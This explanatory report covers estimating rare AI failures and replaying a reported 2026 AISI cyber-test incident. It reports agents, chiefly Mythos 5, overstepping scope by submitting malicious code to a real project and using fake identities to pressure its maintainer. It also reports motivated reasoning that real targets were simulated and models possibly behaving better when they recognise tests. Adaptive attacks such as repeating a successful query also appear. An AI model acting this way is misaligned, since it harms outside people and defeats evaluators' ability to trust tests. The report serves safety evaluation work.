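When τ is above the highest value in the test, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large n is. But with about 2,300 test queries and none above τ, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 73% on the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. The formula works for interpolating within the range of the test, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the test. For a much larger set, an analyst would have to fit a tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues'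 method, so that it uses the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence.

### When test queries differ from real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In their experiments, one model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, so the assumption held by design.

Even then, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose that one query in 300 uses an unusually effective trick. A test of 100 queries has a 72% chance of including none, while 10,000 queries in real use will include about 33. If the test includes none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary queries.

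Schwarzer and Niekum used the Gumbel-tail method to forecast answers that begin with an offensive word, testing it on 85,601 real prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each of the eleven models, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where a model's forecast was worst, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no consistent trend from small models to large ones.

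These figures make the method look worse than it is, because the test used only 44 prompts and the researchers report each model's worst case. When they used 5,000 test prompts and other scores, such as the length or toxicity of the text, four of five forecasts were too high on average. The researchers suggest that some scores level off near an upper limit while the fitted line keeps rising, which would make the forecasts too high. The results still show that the tendency to overestimate, which looked reassuring in Jones and colleagues' tests, does not hold for every set of queries.

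Forecasts get worse when the test prompts and the later prompts come from different distributions. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum had a model guard a password against users who tried to extract it. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the later prompts from the other types, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error roughly doubled.

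A developer may not notice such a difference in advance. If two in a million real queries use a new method of attack, almost any comparison of test and real queries will miss the difference, but a million real queries have an 86% chance of including at least one that uses it.

Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that ordinary use changes slowly enough for forecasting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 types of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. But most of the largest errors occurred because the simulation did not fully reproduce the software around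 the model, such as its tools. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The change in users' conversations between releases therefore had a fairly small effect on the forecasts. This supports the shared-distribution assumption for behaviours that are common enough to count directly. OpenAI set its detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about one reply in 33,000, so the study cannot show whether the assumption holds for one-in-a-billion failures.

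Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large remainder, and train the model so that its results on the test set better predict its worst results on the remainder. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts made the models' replies unusable, but a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

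### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker does not draw queries at random. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not learn from the model's answers, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

An attacker's simplest adjustment is to repeat a promising query. In the worked example, the best of 100,000 queries produces a harmful answer 1.7% of the time, so someone who sends it 100 times has an 81% chance of getting at least one. Aggregate risk leaves this out because it counts each query once. An attacker can also try different wordings and keep the best, as Angell and colleagues did with their paraphrases. If the attacker then publishes the result, thousands of people may send the same query. Wu and Hilton study very rare failures partly because inputs that almost never occur by chance can become common once someone chooses them deliberately.

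Testers can imitate attackers by searching for the most effective query. Jones and colleagues object that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or look in the wrong place and miss ones that do matter. The first objection is stronger for accidental failures than for deliberate misuse, because rarity offers little protection against an attacker who is also searching. For deliberate misuse, the worst-query risk among random queries is better treated as a minimum.

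Searching and importance sampling both require testers to produce many harmful outputs. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe enough, so they prefer to extrapolate from milder results.

### Errors in judging harm

All these estimates depend on a rule for deciding which outputs are harmful. Jones and colleagues checked for a keyword, so a refusal that mentioned it would count as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a language model to judge outputs, and they list its mistakes as a limitation.

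For rare events, a judge's false alarms distort the estimate more than its missed cases. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a judge that misses half the harmful answers halves the estimate, while one that instead wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers makes it about 11 times too high. Importance sampling cannot correct these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, whether or not they are harmful. The comparison with ordinary sampling does not test the judge's accuracy either, because both methods used the same judge.

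The results from 10,000 samples are especially sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries, even if the model never produced a harmful one. For Olmo-3-7B, only 17.9% of queries were flagged, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 1 in 50,000 if it is the same for every query. If it is also the same for every model, false alarms could account for at most about 18% of queries for any model, far below the 74% flagged for Llama-3.1-8B. But models phrase their refusals differently, and the judge may misclassify some phrasings more often than others.

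Researchers can measure false alarms by reading a sample of the flagged answers. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among the far larger number of answers the judge passed. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge does not recognise, in which case drawing more samples would not reveal them.

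## Replaying an AI incident in simulation

An AI agent's worst failure may be a single run that lasts many hours, unlike a chatbot's harmful answer. To estimate how likely the failure was, researchers have to restart the model partway through that run and watch what it does. The UK AI Security Institute did this more than 2,000 times after a test went wrong in July 2026.

### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models that AISI used to compare two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

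In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The AI Incident Database records all 19 actions as a single entry, *Incident 1633*.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 95% interval is about 11% to 35% if the runs are treated as independent, but they were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

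### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainer a "persona", as if the exercise's designers had invented this person. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the attack would affect real people. Another AI model, with no internet access, made up the response to each action the agent took. The researchers ran each tested model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16,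 for a total of 225 runs per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs that included 16 clarifications about the target, which puts the 95% lower bound on its rate of continuing at 89%. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12% (95% interval 3% to 31%). The explicit order therefore worked much better than the clarifications alone, but it did not always stop the attack.

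The facts did change what Mythos 5 said when asked separately about the attack. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human developers keep in their projects. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning" because all the invalid reasons they found favoured continuing the attack.

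The ten models continued the attack in 42% of runs overall, counting preparations as well as attempts. Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued it, but Opus 5.5 never did.

These rates apply to a run that has already gone badly wrong. AISI describes only one of Mythos 5's 43 original runs as getting as far as submitting malicious code. The replays show that Mythos 5 was almost certain to continue from that point, but not how often it would reach it. The other models also started from a plan that Mythos 5 had made, which they might never have made themselves.

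### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic also condemned Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). In September, Anthropic had published replays of three of its own four incidents. In one, Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic restarted the run with different evidence added:

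| Added evidence | Runs with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per row. If there were 48, the true rate in the last row could be as high as 6%. As in AISI's replays, the model responded more to a lack of permission than to evidence that the target was real.

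Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. One of Anthropic's internal research models broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that moment, it stopped only about one time in 18. Someone reading only the incident record would see that the model chose to end the attack, but not that it was far more likely to continue.

Anthropic then gave the same situations to other models and checked whether they held back on the next step. These figures are approximate:

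| Model | Mythos 5's incident | Research model's incident | Opus 4.7's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 20–41% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | almost 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 looks perfectly safe in the first incident and very unsafe in the second, so anyone who replayed only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its safety.

### From a replay to an overall risk

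The overall risk of failure per use is a sum over all the scenarios that could arise:

risk = sum of P(scenario) × P(failure given that scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum will count some failures twice. A replay, like the test behind Anthropic's 1.5% escape rate, estimates only the second factor. Suppose that a model fails in 5 of 25 replays, or 20%, and that nobody knows how common the scenario is:

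| Scenario arises once in | Risk per use | Expected failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 uses | 1 in 5 million | 2 |
| 1,000 uses | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 |

With 25 replays, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 7% to 41%, a factor of six. More replays would narrow that range but would not change the thousandfold difference between the rows.

The weights given to different situations can also determine which model is safer. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5's incident, Opus 5 never went ahead and Mythos 5.1 did so about 15% of the time. In replays of the research model's incident, Opus 5 went ahead almost 100% of the time and Mythos 5.1 did so 25% of the time. If these were the only two dangerous situations, the first would have to be more than five times as common as the second for Opus 5 to be the safer model.

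The weight for the July test depends on who is using the model. Ordinary customers could not buy the configurations that AISI tested, so that exact scenario should hardly ever arise for them. But AISI says such conditions have been common among organisations that evaluate leading models.

### Generating scenarios automatically

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing a model in many situations. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, or has a model write it. An "auditor" model then plays out the scenario and simulates the results of the tested model's actions.

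Järviniemi and colleagues used AISI's version of Petri to run 100 varied cyber challenges. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
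| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour seen in July was therefore not limited to one network or one model. Opus 5 was the auditor and also classified every run, including its own, so any blind spot it has could affect the whole table.

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run, but they gave different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome, and OpenAI's later models, Sol and Astra, did attack. For Opus 5.5, zero attacks in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1% on the attack rate, or 3% if the three runs of each scenario always have the same outcome.

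A different set of scenarios can give a very different rate. Anthropic simulated cyber challenges that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. For Mythos 5.1, that is about 100 times the rate in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic and AISI counted different harms, so both figures may be right, but neither is a general rate of harm for Mythos 5.1.

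Analysts also cannot treat the average over 100 generated scenarios as the probability of failure in real use. UNSEEN's simulated seasons are equally plausible, but researchers choose Petri scenarios because they might provoke a failure. Importance sampling can correct for this selection only when the probabilities are known, and nobody knows how often real tasks resemble each of AISI's 100 challenges.

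Tests built from real usage data avoid much of this problem. OpenAI simulated deployment using users' past conversations, and common situations came up about as often as they did in practice. But a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing a situation that arises once in a million.

### Realism and prediction

Some simulations are hard for models to tell from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) used simulated coding work inside an AI company to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. The models could not reliably distinguish the simulated runs from real deployment data, and they considered the possibility of a test much less often than in standard Petri.

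That result does not hold in every simulation. In the 100 cyber challenges, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A scenario can also be realistic but almost never occur, so its realism does not determine its weight.

The record on prediction is worse. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour to be roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in AISI's later scenarios Mythos 5's attack rate was 60% and Opus 4.8's was 8%. The test may explain part of this gap, since Opus 4.8 reached its limit on text length in 153 of 200 runs. But even if all of its roughly 16 attacks came in the other 47 runs, its attack rate in those runs would be only 34%.

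Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When a risk estimate sums over scenarios, leaving one out gives it a probability of zero.

AISI's scenarios ranked two models in the same order as the real runs. In July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs and Sol in 3%. In simulation, their attack rates were 60% and 7%. This is weak support for the simulation, because AISI designed the scenarios after the incident and the July figures count any unsanctioned action. A proper test would compare a forecast made before release with what happened afterwards. OpenAI did this for its deployment simulations, but only for misbehaviour common enough to count.

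### Better behaviour or better recognition

During a test, a model may attack more freely if it suspects its surroundings are simulated, which would make the test overstate the danger. But if it suspects that someone is checking whether it respects limits, it may behave better than usual, and the test would then understate the danger.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate could be an overestimate for the first reason. But models can also describe real surroundings as simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that models thought they were in a simulation. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings aren't real.

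The second suspicion makes it hard to explain why newer Claude models attacked less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the drop.

The evidence that models recognize tests comes mainly from their reasoning. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, and in replays of the July attack, models that suspected such a test generally refrained from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

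Anthropic has some evidence that behaviour improved. It found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its models on a test kept out of training, and that more alignment training reduced it, but models might recognise that test too. The single-step replays are somewhat more persuasive because everything the models saw of the outside world came from the original incidents, with no simulated website to reveal that it was a test. Mythos 5.1 held back more often than Mythos 5 in all three replays, and was more willing to acknowledge that the systems were real.

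Test recognition can explain the whole decline only if the newer models recognise almost every test. Suppose that a newer model attacked in 60% of the runs it did not recognise as tests, the same rate as Mythos 5, and in none of the others. If it recognised 80% of the tests, its attack rate would be 12%. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of them. The models' written reasoning cannot rule out recognition this frequent, because they do not always write down what affects their behaviour.

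A clean record is also weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. If Opus 5.5 recognised 80% of its 300 runs as tests, only 60 show what it does when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound on its attack rate in such cases rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognised all 300, there are no runs from which to estimate that rate.
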